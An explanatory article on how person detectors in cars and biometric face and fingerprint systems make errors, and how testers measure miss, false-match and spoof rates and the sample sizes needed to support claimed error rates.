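# Testing person detectors and biometric systems under degraded conditions, spoofing and distribution shift

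## What do person detectors and biometric systems decide, and how can they be wrong?

A person detector reports whether a human is present in sensor data, and where. The data may come from an ordinary camera, a thermal camera, a radar or a lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser light. Many new cars use a person detector to brake for pedestrians, and driverless taxis could not run without one. A biometric system, unlike a person detector, establishes who someone is, using a body trait such as the face, a fingerprint or the iris. In verification, a person claims an identity and the system compares their trait with the record for that identity, as a phone does when its owner looks at it. In identification, the system searches a whole database for the person, who may not have claimed an identity.

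Person detectors and biometric systems work in much the same way. A sensor takes a measurement, software reduces it to a number called the score, and the system compares the score with a fixed threshold. If the score is at or above the threshold, the system decides that a person is present, or that two faces belong to the same person. The score is only evidence, so the system can report a person or a match when there is none, or miss a real one.

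### From sensor to decision

A car's camera captures many images a second. A neural network, a program trained on labelled examples, marks out regions of each image and gives each region a score for every class of object it was trained to detect, such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". If a region scores 0.81 for "pedestrian" and the engineers have set the threshold at 0.5, the software reports a pedestrian there, and other software determines whether to brake.

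A fatal crash left an unusually full public record of those later stages. In March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct the seconds before the crash. The car's software combined data from a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, tracked each object, and classed it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It used the class and the tracking history to predict where the object would go. If that path crossed the car's own, the software changed course or braked.

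The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classed her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, the class kept changing between vehicle, "other" and bicycle. Each change erased her tracking history, so the software treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping in time would have required harder braking than the design allowed. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

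The software never classed her as a pedestrian. A person detector's sensors can register someone for more than five seconds without its software recognizing that a human is there.

A phone's face verifier follows a similar sequence. According to Apple's guide *Biometric security*, the camera first looks for a face and checks that the eyes are open and directed at the screen. It then projects thousands of infrared dots to build a depth map and takes an infrared picture. A neural network turns these into a mathematical representation and compares it with the owner's stored one. In the terms of Mansfield and Wayman's *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (2002), the capture is a sample, the representation consists of features, the owner's record is a template, and the comparison produces a matching score. The phone unlocks if the score clears the threshold.

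A system can compare one score with more than one threshold. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, a face can fail to match but still score above a second, lower threshold. If the user then immediately enters the passcode, the phone takes another capture and adds it to the owner's record. This lets the system adapt to changes in appearance, such as a new beard.

A matcher alone is a poor defence against a good photograph of the owner, because the photograph resembles the owner. A separate function, presentation attack detection, is therefore needed to distinguish a live, honest user from someone who shows the sensor an artefact such as a photo or a mask (a presentation attack, or spoof). Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* explains that the phone matches against depth, which flat pictures lack. Apple also trained a second neural network to spot spoofs. Help Net Security's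 *How Apple's Face ID works, learns, and protects* noted that the company had offered no specific information about how that network works, but detectors of this type generally score how closely a capture resembles a live face and apply a threshold to the score. Both networks must accept a capture before the phone unlocks, so an error by either can lock out the owner, but an attacker has to get past both.

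### Two errors and one threshold

Each of the three systems can give a wrong yes or a wrong no. The car's detector can raise a false alarm or miss a pedestrian, the face verifier can make a false match or a false non-match, and the attack detector can accept a spoof or reject an honest user. The invented scores below show a pedestrian detector at two thresholds.

| What the image region holds | Score | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.70 |
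|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing in daylight | 0.95 | correct report | correct report |
| Child on the kerb | 0.75 | correct report | correct report |
| Adult pushing a bicycle at night | 0.58 | correct report | **miss** |
| Adult in a dark coat, heavy rain | 0.35 | **miss** | **miss** |
| Shop-window dummy | 0.64 | **false alarm** | correct silence |
| Shadow of a signpost | 0.45 | **false alarm** | correct silence |
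| Postbox | 0.22 | correct silence | correct silence |
| Empty road | 0.03 | correct silence | correct silence |

At 0.40 the detector misses one of the four people and raises two false alarms. At 0.70 it raises no false alarms but misses two people. No threshold classifies all eight correctly, because the dummy scores higher than two of the people. Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. To reduce both, engineers have to use a better sensor or better training so that the scores for people and non-people overlap less.

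Face matching works the same way, except that the cases are pairs of pictures. In its tests of face recognition software, NIST (2019), the US standards institute, declares a match when the score equals or exceeds the threshold. A high enough threshold eliminates false matches but also rejects almost every pair that shows the same person. False non-matches happen when someone's appearance or the image itself has changed, as NIST explains, and false matches happen when two people's faces look alike once digitised. Better lighting therefore reduces false non-matches much more than it reduces false matches between identical twins.

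### Which error costs more

Where to set the threshold depends on who is harmed by each kind of error. If a car's detector misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, but false alarms also cause harm. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles in the US because their automatic braking could come on too early. The company's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316*, attributes the problem to camera software that Hyundai had "conservatively tuned" to detect impending crashes. Hyundai had received 376 reports about the system, including four of cars hit from behind and four alleged injuries, according to Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026). Truck drivers have complained that overpass shadows and guardrails on curves set off their brakes, according to Land Line's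 *NHTSA*.

Part of the difficulty is the number of images a detector must judge. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, nearly all of them with nobody in the car's path. A detector that raises a false alarm on one such image in 100,000 does so about once an hour. Engineers can require a detection in several images before the car brakes, but this leaves less time to stop for a pedestrian. Hyundai's tuning favoured braking, while Uber's one-second delay favoured avoiding false alarms. The US braking rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), includes tests for both unnecessary braking and failure to brake.

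At an automated border gate, a false match is the worse error because it lets someone in on another person's passport, while a false non-match sends an honest traveller to an officer's desk for a few minutes. The operator therefore has good reason to set a high threshold and staff the desk. On a phone, a false non-match is "merely an inconvenience", as NIST's Patrick Grother put it, and a second try usually fixes it. In a search of a large database, a false match puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny. A bank that opens accounts by selfie may lose an honest customer for good if the system twice mistakes her for a spoof, especially if the bank offers no other way to apply.

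The same matching error can harm different people depending on what the user claims. Someone unlocking a phone claims to be in the system's records, so a false match admits an impostor. Someone applying for a welfare scheme open only to newcomers claims *not* to be in the records, so a false match turns away an honest applicant. Mansfield and Wayman found that specialists in access control called a wrong match a "false acceptance" while specialists in large identification systems called it a "false rejection", so they defined acceptance and rejection by the user's claim.

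### Four stresses that need four tests

These errors also occur in good conditions. Four other factors make them more likely in use, and testers have to distinguish these factors because a test that reveals one can miss the others.

The most familiar cause of misses is a degraded signal, when the person is in plain view but the sensor captures less information about them. Kia's *Limitations of Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist*, a page of an owner's manual, warns that the car's automatic braking may not work normally in heavy rain, snow or thick fog, in sun glare, or with dirt on the camera lens. Darkness matters most on the road, since more than three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen outside daylight, according to NHTSA. Because these conditions vary by degree, a tester can keep the person and the scene the same, thicken the fog or dim the light step by step, and record where the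 misses begin.

Even a perfect sensor would not help with occlusion. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that on 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School*. On that account, the detector worked but the car still hit the child. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough given the school, the hour and the children nearby. An occlusion test has to control how much of the body shows and for how long before impact, and the result depends on the car's speed as much as on its detector. Face recognition has a milder version of the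 problem when a mask or scarf leaves only part of the face to compare.

A deliberate attacker looks for the system's weak spot, so an error rate measured on honest users does not estimate how often someone could fool a phone with a mask of its owner. The main international standard for measuring biometric errors, from ISO (2021), excludes people who are deliberately trying to subvert the system. Testing for attacks requires skilled people to build artefacts such as masks and keep trying, with results reported separately for each type of artefact, since an attacker will use whichever works best.

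The last stress is distribution shift, a change in the mix of inputs between testing and use. It can cause errors even when each input is sharp, unobstructed and genuine. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that has learned to treat grass as a sign of a cow and fails on cows elsewhere. A similar shift occurs when children use a face verifier built mainly around adults. Help Net Security cautioned that Face ID might not suit under-13s, whose distinctive features may not have fully developed. Simulating fog will not reveal these errors, so the tester has to collect data from the new place or population and measure again.

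The Tempe crash combined different stresses. It was dark and the woman wore a dark coat, but radar and lidar both detected her. The NTSB traced the failure to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Tests at marked crossings in increasing darkness could have gone well without revealing this problem.

### What "robust" can mean

A failure in fog counts against a system only if its maker committed to handling fog. In the car industry, a driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, includes limits of place, weather, time of day and type of road. The idea also applies to biometrics, where the operating domain covers the users as well. Apple, for instance, says it designed Face ID to work with hats, scarves and many types of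 sunglasses, indoors and outdoors, and in total darkness.

Uber's stated operating domain in Tempe covered designated, pre-mapped roads, speeds up to 45 mph and most weather except heavy rain and snow, with no restriction on lighting. The software kept the car on the mapped roads, while the human operator had to watch for the weather. The stated domain included conditions the system was not designed to handle. A person crossing mid-block on a dry night fell inside that domain, so a tester relying on it would have had good reason to try that case.

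The statement "This detector is robust" is too vague to be true or false. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) found the notion ill-defined, with different branches of machine learning using it in different senses. A claim worth testing specifies the error, the limit on it and the range of conditions, as in "This detector misses at most one adult in a thousand within 40 metres, in fog with at least 100 metres of visibility."

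A maker can rescue almost any claim by narrowing the domain it applies to. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* accepts further restrictions where a developer can't otherwise show that a vehicle is safe, but it also requires the vehicle to detect when its conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state. Listing exclusions in an owner's manual meets neither requirement. Some cars partly meet them. When snow or rain covers the sensor on a Hyundai, the braking system may shut off temporarily and show the driver a warning, according to Hyundai's *Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist malfunction and limitations*. BSI (2023) has a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions where a system will actually run, which may include some that its engineers never designed for.

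Excluding conditions from a system's stated domain works badly for attacks, because attackers can read the list of exclusions and pick something on it. If a phone maker left silicone masks out of its stated domain, a thief who read it would know to try one. For attacks, the domain has to describe what materials the attacker can get and how long they can keep trying.

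## How are error rates measured in a standard test?

To check a claim such as "misses at most one adult in a thousand", testers run the system on cases with known answers, count the errors, and divide by the number of chances to make one. Most disputes are about what counts as a chance. For a person detector, it could be each labelled person in each image, or each pedestrian a car drives towards. For a face verifier, it could be a single comparison or a traveller's whole visit to the gate. This choice can greatly change a system's measured error rate.

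### Matching boxes to people

A person detector draws rectangles, called boxes, around the people it detects in an image. Human annotators also draw boxes around the people in the test images. Testers decide whether a predicted box and an annotator's box refer to the same person by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, a ratio known as intersection over union. Many benchmarks follow the protocol of the Caltech Pedestrian Dataset, which consists of video filmed from a moving car. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) explains that this protocol counts a match when the ratio exceeds 50 percent.

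Suppose an annotator draws a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall around a person. If the detector predicts a box of the same size but 10 pixels too far left, the two boxes share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover together. That ratio, 0.6, is high enough to count as a match. If the predicted box is 15 pixels too far left, the ratio falls to 0.45 and the testers record two errors, a miss and a false alarm, even though the detector found the person.

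Testers also need rules for awkward cases. On the benchmark of the Eurocity Persons Dataset, a collection of street images, if a detector draws several boxes on one person, only the highest-scoring box counts as correct and the others count as false alarms. The benchmark treats people behind glass, people sitting or lying down, and groups too small or crowded to label one by one as "ignore regions", where neither detections nor misses affect the score. The score therefore doesn't reflect whether a detector finds a pedestrian lying in the road, even though a car must avoid hitting that person.

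Testers once cut images into small windows and scored the detector on each window separately. *Pedestrian Detection*, the paper that introduced the Caltech data, found that these scores can fail to predict performance on full images, so benchmarks now use full images.

### Curves and single scores

Once the boxes are matched, testers compute the miss rate and the number of false alarms per image at each threshold. The miss rate is the number of missed people divided by the number of labelled people. Changing the threshold tends to lower one measure and raise the other, so a full result is a curve showing both across thresholds.

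Leaderboards usually rank pedestrian detectors by a single number, the log-average miss rate. Testers measure the miss rate at nine points, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 false alarm per image, and take the geometric mean. This average can hide large differences between detectors. Suppose detector A misses 10 percent of people at all nine points, while detector B misses 30 percent at the four points with the fewest false alarms, 10 percent at the middle point and 3.3 percent at the four with the most. Both have a log-average miss rate of 10 percent, but B misses three times as many people as A when few false alarms can be tolerated.

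Even the strictest point in this range allows too many false alarms for a car. The 2015 paper describes 0.1 false alarms per image as a reasonable working condition for a real system. At 30 images a second, that is 10,800 false alarms an hour, and the strictest point still allows more than 1,000. Most are outside the car's path or disappear in the next image, so the car's software can discard many of them. But this filtering also changes the miss rate, so the finished car's error rates do not match any point on the benchmark's curve.

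Average precision, the other common score, is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so a perfect detector scores 1. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of people found, or one minus the miss rate. The score depends on how crowded the images are. A detector that finds 90 of 100 people in a thousand busy images and raises ten false alarms has a precision of 90 percent. If it finds nine of ten people in a thousand images of a quiet road and again raises ten false alarms, its precision is 47 percent, though its miss rate and number of false alarms are the same.

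Scores also depend on which people the testers include. On the Eurocity Persons Dataset's *Detection benchmark*, now closed to new entries, the best daytime detector had a log-average miss rate of 4.2 percent on the "reasonable" subset, which leaves out the hardest cases. Its rate was 13.9 percent on all labelled people and 21.6 percent on partly hidden people. The choice of subset can also change how detectors rank. A version of the detector YOLOv3 had a lower miss rate than Faster R-CNN on the reasonable subset (9.7 percent against 10.1) but a higher one on partly hidden people (40.1 percent against 38.1).

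### From images to encounters

None of these scores gives the chance that a car will fail to detect a particular pedestrian. Suppose a detector misses 10 percent of labelled people, image by image. A car approaches 100 pedestrians, one at a time, for four seconds each, with a camera taking 30 images a second. The detector then misses the pedestrian in 1,200 of 12,000 images. Those misses could come from ten pedestrians who are never detected, or from all 100 going undetected for a tenth of the approach, or 0.4 seconds each. The car may hit ten people in the first case and nobody in the second, because at 30 mph it travels only about five metres in 0.4 seconds, which matters little unless the gap comes at the last moment. The miss rate is the same in both cases, and a test set of unrelated still images can't show which one applies.

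Real misses tend to come in runs, because whatever caused one, such as a dark coat, is usually still there a thirtieth of a second later. A car maker therefore needs to know how often long runs occur. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a stopped car ahead. The software that tracks objects from image to image drops the car after nine consecutive misses, and by the researchers' calculation five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and the miss rate were 10 percent, the chance of missing the car in all 14 images of a given series would be 1 in 100 trillion. When the misses share a cause, 14 in a row could be quite common. The researchers also count a miss as hazardous only if it falls within a region of interest.

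The most direct remedy is to count encounters. Testers would record continuous approaches and count a failure whenever the detector had not steadily reported the person by the last point at which the car could stop. But the 12,000 chances in the example would then shrink to 100, far too few to support a claim of one miss in a thousand.

### Weighing misses by danger

Researchers have also tried to keep the image-by-image count while giving more weight to dangerous misses. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024) calls the standard metrics "safety-agnostic" and instead uses the apparent motion between successive images to identify dangerous misses, which requires no extra labelling. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that the usual subset can leave out a pedestrian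 standing directly in front of the car, and proposes separate scores for people in that position.

The distance at which an object becomes critical depends on speed. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats an object as critical if it is nearer than the safe distance given by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for how much room a car needs. The metric also accounts for how long the detector took to find the object and how severe a collision would be. A simpler measure is time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, so a stationary object 40 metres ahead of a car doing 10 metres a second is four seconds from impact. *EPSM* (2025) combines time to collision with the severity of the crash that a missed detection could cause. According to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable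 Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), an advantage of distance-based metrics is that they directly supply the cut-off between critical and harmless, whereas with time to collision someone has to choose one.

A more serious weakness of time to collision is that it assumes everyone keeps moving as they are now. A child standing on the kerb has no time to collision because the child's path and the car's do not cross, but one step into the road would change that. Some metrics therefore consider everywhere the other party could get to, which errs toward overstating the danger. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that one such measure stayed high even after both vehicles had stopped.

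That paper mainly proposes expressing each error in terms of braking. For a miss, it computes the constant deceleration the car would need to avoid the collision, given its reaction time. Take a car doing 15 metres a second (about 34 mph), a reaction time of half a second and a pedestrian standing in the lane. If the detector reports the pedestrian at 40 metres, the car must brake at 3.5 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary. If the report comes one second later, at 25 metres, the car needs 6.4, close to an emergency stop. After another half second it needs more than 11, beyond most cars even on a dry road. By contrast, a one-second miss at 100 metres raises the requirement only from 1.2 to 1.5. For false alarms, the paper adds up the speed the car loses by braking unnecessarily. In one of its examples, a persistent false alarm slowed the car by 26 km/h, which testers would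 not see if they looked at each image separately.

Weighted metrics help engineers decide which misses to fix first, but they do not measure the chance of missing someone in an encounter. The formulas are also based on different assumptions about how people move and cars brake, so two of them may rank the same detectors differently.

### Comparisons and transactions

In biometric testing, Mansfield and Wayman distinguish errors made in a single comparison from errors made in a transaction, which may include several attempts. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares a match, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects. Two further rates cover cases where the system has nothing to compare. The failure-to-enrol rate is the share of people for whom the system can't create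 a usable record, and the failure-to-acquire rate (FTA) is the share of later attempts in which it captures no usable sample.

A user experiences only the outcome of the transaction. For a verifier that allows one attempt, Mansfield and Wayman's formulas for the false accept rate (FAR) and false reject rate (FRR) reduce to:

FAR = FMR × (1 − FTA)

FRR = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR

Suppose a fingerprint reader at an office door has an FMR of 0.01 percent, an FNMR of 1 percent and an FTA of 2 percent. Its false reject rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 2.98 percent, about three times the FNMR that a vendor might advertise. Its false accept rate is 0.0098 percent, slightly below the FMR, because an impostor whose finger won't scan can't get in either.

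If each user had three attempts and the attempts were independent, a genuine user would fail all three about once in 38,000 visits, and an impostor's chance of being accepted would roughly triple, to about 1 in 3,400. The impostor figure is fairly safe as an upper estimate, but the figure for genuine users is much too optimistic. Someone with dry or worn fingertips will probably fail the second attempt for the same reason as the first, so most of the failures fall on a few people. Mansfield and Wayman average error rates over users rather than attempts, because otherwise frequent users and those who need several tries would count for more.

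These figures leave out people who could not enrol, but a "generalised" false reject rate includes them. If 5 percent of staff cannot enrol with the reader above, its generalised false reject rate is 7.8 percent.

Testers also measure the FMR using impostors who simply present their own finger or face against someone else's record. Tests with fakes need their own error rates: APCER for attacks that get through and BPCER for honest users wrongly flagged as attacks.

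### Searching a large gallery

In identification, every record in the database, known as the gallery, is another chance of a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search for someone who is *not* in the gallery returns at least one false match is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

where N is the number of people in the gallery. With an FMR of one in a million and a gallery of 10,000, the chance is about 1 percent. With 100,000 people it is 9.5 percent, and with a million it is 63 percent. (It isn't 100 percent because some searches return two or more false matches and others return none. The average is one per search.) The standard name for this chance is the false-positive identification rate.

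Searching a large gallery therefore requires an extremely low false match rate (FMR). In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), algorithms searched mugshots of 12 million people. To limit false positives to one search in 400, an algorithm needed an FMR of about one in five billion. Thresholds that strict cause misses. When the testers allowed only one false positive per thousand searches, the two most accurate algorithms at that setting missed between 3 and 5 percent of the people who were in the gallery. With no threshold and a human reviewing the candidates, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1 percent of searches. A vendor could quote either figure for the same software. The higher figure applies to an automatic system with no reviewer, and the lower one to a detective with one photo and time to look.

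The formula fails when comparisons aren't independent, and they often aren't, because relatives look alike and so, on average, do people of the same national origin. Grother and colleagues found that twins very often matched each other even at strict thresholds, and they estimated that the mugshot collection contained hundreds of thousands of twins. Suppose that in the million-person example all the false matches came from 1 percent of searches. Each of those searches would return about 100 false matches, the average over all searches would still be one, and the chance that a search returned any false match would be 1 percent instead of 63. The formula can also underestimate that chance, because an FMR measured on randomly chosen pairs will be too low if the gallery is drawn mostly from one country and the people searched for come from the same country.

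The software may also break the assumption. Some algorithms search an index instead of comparing the face with every record, and some adjust their scores to the size of the gallery to keep false positives steady. A verification system can compare the user with a hidden set of other people and adjust the score accordingly. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2007) therefore forbids testers to present scores from a one-to-many search as verification results without justification.

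### Technology, scenario and operational tests

Biometric standards, including ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), recognise three kinds of evaluation, and each lacks something that another provides.

| Evaluation | What testers run | What they control | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Software on stored samples | Every input, so they can repeat the test exactly | How people behave at the sensor |
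| Scenario | A complete system with volunteers in a simulated setting | The surroundings, the instructions and who takes part | Exact repetition, and usually size |
| Operational | An installed system with its real users | Very little | Repeatability, and often certainty about who each user was |

In a technology evaluation, testers can compare every sample with every other person's record, so a thousand volunteers provide 999,000 different-person comparisons, although these are not independent. The error rate depends on which samples are collected. Mansfield and Wayman advise collecting samples that are neither too hard nor too easy for the algorithms, which they call the "Three Bears" rule. This helps testers compare algorithms, but because the difficulty was chosen to separate them, there is no reason to expect the same error rate at an airport.

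Scenario evaluations include the awkward step in which volunteers have to find the sensor and stand still. However, people who object strongly to biometrics rarely volunteer, and people with regular jobs or disabilities may be underrepresented. Volunteers who test several devices in one session also get better as they go, so testers have to randomise the order of the devices.

An operational evaluation tests a system on its actual users in its actual setting, but it is hard to establish whether each person is who they claim to be. When a border gate rejects someone, its log does not show whether the person was an honest traveller or an impostor. The gate logs an accepted impostor like any other successful match, so false accepts are particularly hard to count.

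Tests of person detectors fall into much the same categories. The benchmarks described above are technology evaluations, driving a car at a dummy on a test track is a scenario evaluation, and logs from cars on public roads are operational evidence.

### Thresholds, sequestered data and discarded images

Testers can follow all these definitions and still make a system look more accurate than it is, for example by choosing the threshold after seeing the scores. Suppose a tester collects 999 independent impostor scores and sets the threshold just above the highest. The tester can truthfully report no false accepts in that sample, but the next impostor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than all of them. The tester needs new data to measure the error rate, because the first set was used to choose the threshold.

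Testers have another reason to fix the threshold first when they use live volunteers. Mansfield and Wayman note that people present a finger more carefully when the system is strict than when it is lenient, so recalculating the results at another threshold afterwards may give the wrong answer. A deployed system also keeps its threshold when conditions change, and Grother and colleagues point out that a new camera or population then generally shifts both error rates. If testers choose a new threshold for each dataset to report every FNMR at the same FMR, they hide any rise in false matches that an operator would have faced.

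Developers who have seen the test data can tune their software to it, even without intending to cheat. NIST keeps its face images sequestered, so developers never have access to them. They submit compiled software, and NIST runs it without training or altering it. The 2007 ISO/IEC standard calls a collection "tainted" if a supplier has possessed it, provided equipment used to collect it, or tuned a system on it. Testers who can't avoid tainted data must report this. The standard also warns that slightly altering the images is generally not enough to make them safe to reuse. NIST let developers submit a new algorithm every four months, so a persistent developer could still learn something from each round of scores, though much less than from the images themselves.

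NIST's face evaluations are ongoing. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported that an Entrust algorithm ranked 178th in one verification category as of 23 January 2026, up from 289th for its predecessor. The comparison is fair because NIST tests on data withheld from developers, but a buyer still needs the error rates, since a rank does not show how often the algorithm fails.

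Leaving out unusable images can lower the reported error rate more than tuning does. Suppose 1,000 honest users each try once, the software cannot process 50 of the images because they are too poor, and it wrongly rejects 10 of the other 950 users. A vendor who drops the 50 can report an error rate of 1.1 percent, although 6 percent of the users failed. A system can also improve its matching figures by refusing more images. Grother and colleagues prevent this by counting a search as a miss whenever the software fails to process the image. For fraud checks, they recommend treating such a failure as an alarm, since someone who wants to avoid being found has a reason to submit a bad photo.

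Poor images may be discarded before the test begins. The 2007 standard requires testers to report the share of samples discarded beforehand, which it calls the failure at source rate. Mansfield and Wayman would allow exclusions only for reasons fixed in advance and unrelated to the match scores. They warn that some vendors' software records a user's sample only if it matches, which removes false non-matches from the data.

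Some exclusions are legitimate. Grother and colleagues inspected 600 mugshot pairs that leading algorithms had failed to match. About 30 percent included a picture of a tattoo that contained a face, and about 15 percent showed two different people wrongly labelled as one. No algorithm could have matched these pairs, and the researchers estimate that they alone accounted for a miss rate of about 0.18 percent. NIST later removed tattoo pictures and other stray images from its test sets, which lowered every algorithm's miss rate. The lower rates measure the software better, but real databases contain such mistakes too. Grother and colleagues therefore advise adding an allowance for them to every miss rate before predicting how a system will perform in use.

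## How many trials does a claimed error rate need?

A person detector that misses once in 500 trials has a better than even chance of getting through 300 without a miss, so 300 trials with no misses don't show that a detector never misses. The tester can calculate how high the true error rate could be before such a result would be surprising. This highest plausible rate is the confidence bound. The calculation is simple, but it depends on counting the trials properly, because 30,000 recorded results may hold no more information than 200 independent ones.

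### Clean runs and the rule of 3

Suppose each trial goes wrong with probability p and no trial affects another. One trial goes right with probability 1 − p, so N trials all go right with probability (1 − p)^N. By convention, a clean run counts as surprising if it had less than a 5 percent chance of happening, so the bound is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

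p ≈ 3/N

By the rule of 3, a tester who sees no errors in 300 trials can put the error rate at 1 percent or less with 95 percent confidence. This means that a system with a true error rate of 1 percent or worse would get through 300 trials without an error at most 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that the tested system has a 95 percent chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how good such systems usually are.

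For 80 percent confidence, the right-hand side is 0.2 instead of 0.05. The logarithm of 0.2 is about −1.61, so the bound falls to 1.61/N and the test needs only about half as many trials as at 95 percent.

| Claimed error rate | Trials without an error, 95% confidence | Trials without an error, 80% confidence | Trials that yield 30 errors at the claimed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 161 | 3,000 |
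| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,609 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 16,094 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 160,943 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 1,609,438 | 30 million |

A test that allows no errors often fails good systems. If a detector's true miss rate is half the claimed rate, it has a 22 percent chance of passing a test set at 95 percent confidence. A detector ten times better than claimed still fails about one test in four. Allowing one error makes a good detector more likely to pass, but the tester then needs about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995 to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. The tester has to choose between these designs before testing starts. If the tester plans 2,995 trials, sees one error and only then extends the test to 4,740, a detector whose true miss rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5.

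The rule of 3 gives an upper limit on the error rate, but estimating the rate itself requires some errors to count. Mansfield and Wayman describe the rule of 30, which they credit to George Doddington, who worked on NIST's tests of speaker recognition. To be 90 percent confident that the true error rate is within 30 percent of the measured one, a test needs at least 30 errors. This is because the number of errors varies from test to test with a standard deviation of roughly its square root, which is 5.5 for 30 errors. About 90 percent of results fall within 1.64 standard deviations, or nine errors, which is 30 percent of 30. So if a test finds 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials, the true rate is between 0.7 and 1.3 percent with about 90 percent confidence. With 11 errors the margin is 50 percent, and narrowing it to 10 percent takes about 260 errors.

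### Why trials are rarely independent

Both rules assume that trials are independent. Mansfield and Wayman call the rules over-optimistic for biometrics because people differ, so ten attempts by each of 100 people provide less evidence than one attempt by each of 1,000.

Suppose 100 volunteers make ten attempts each on a fingerprint reader, which wrongly rejects 20 of the 1,000 attempts, a rate of 2 percent. If the 20 failures belong to 20 different people, the standard error (the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one) is about 0.4 percentage points. If two people failed all ten of their attempts, it is about 1.4 points, because another 100 volunteers could easily include no one who always fails, or four such people. The 1,000 attempts then give only about as much precision as 100 independent ones. Readers can't tell which case applies if the tester reports only the 2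 percent rate.

A few people often cause a large share of the errors. Mansfield and Wayman describe these people with animal names from a speaker recognition study by Doddington and colleagues. A "goat" is someone the system rejects far more often than average, a "lamb" is someone whose record other people tend to match falsely, and a "wolf" is someone who tends to falsely match other people's records.

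Person detectors have the same problem with video, because misses tend to occur in consecutive frames. Results can also be correlated across different people. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, tested several ways of computing error bounds on a collection of mugshots and found that even the best one sometimes gave bounds that were too narrow. They suggest this may be because police photographed everyone on a given day with the same camera, background and lighting. Similarly, a person detector's results may be correlated for everyone filmed on the same rainy evening.

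### The design effect

Statisticians measure how much information dependence costs with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of trials in each group, such as the attempts by one person or the frames of one video, and r is the correlation between two trials in the same group. If r is 0, trials in a group are no more alike than trials from different groups. If r is 1, they always come out the same way. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

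The formula follows from the variance that Mansfield and Wayman give for a measured false non-match rate. Suppose n people make m attempts each, and their personal error rates vary around an average p with variance σ². The variance of the measured rate is then

σ²/n + (p(1 − p) − σ²)/(mn)

With r = σ²/(p(1 − p)), this becomes p(1 − p)/(mn) × [1 + (m − 1)r]. The first factor is the variance that mn independent trials would give, and the second is the design effect.

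Suppose a tester runs a person detector on 100 video sequences of 300 frames each, and the correlation between frames of the same sequence is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.5, or 150.5, so the 30,000 frames carry as much information as about 199 independent trials. If the detector misses nobody, a tester who treats the frames as independent will calculate an upper bound of 0.01 percent on the miss rate. With 199 trials, the bound is about 1.5 percent, 150 times higher.

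The 1.5 percent also makes sense without the formula. If a test of 100 sequences includes no bad ones, up to about 3 percent of all sequences could still be bad. If the detector misses the person in half the frames of each bad sequence, the overall miss rate is up to about 1.5 percent of frames. This figure is approximate because other patterns of misses can have the same correlation, and some would have shown up sooner. Counting each sequence as one trial gives a bound of 3 percent, which holds for any pattern of misses within a sequence.

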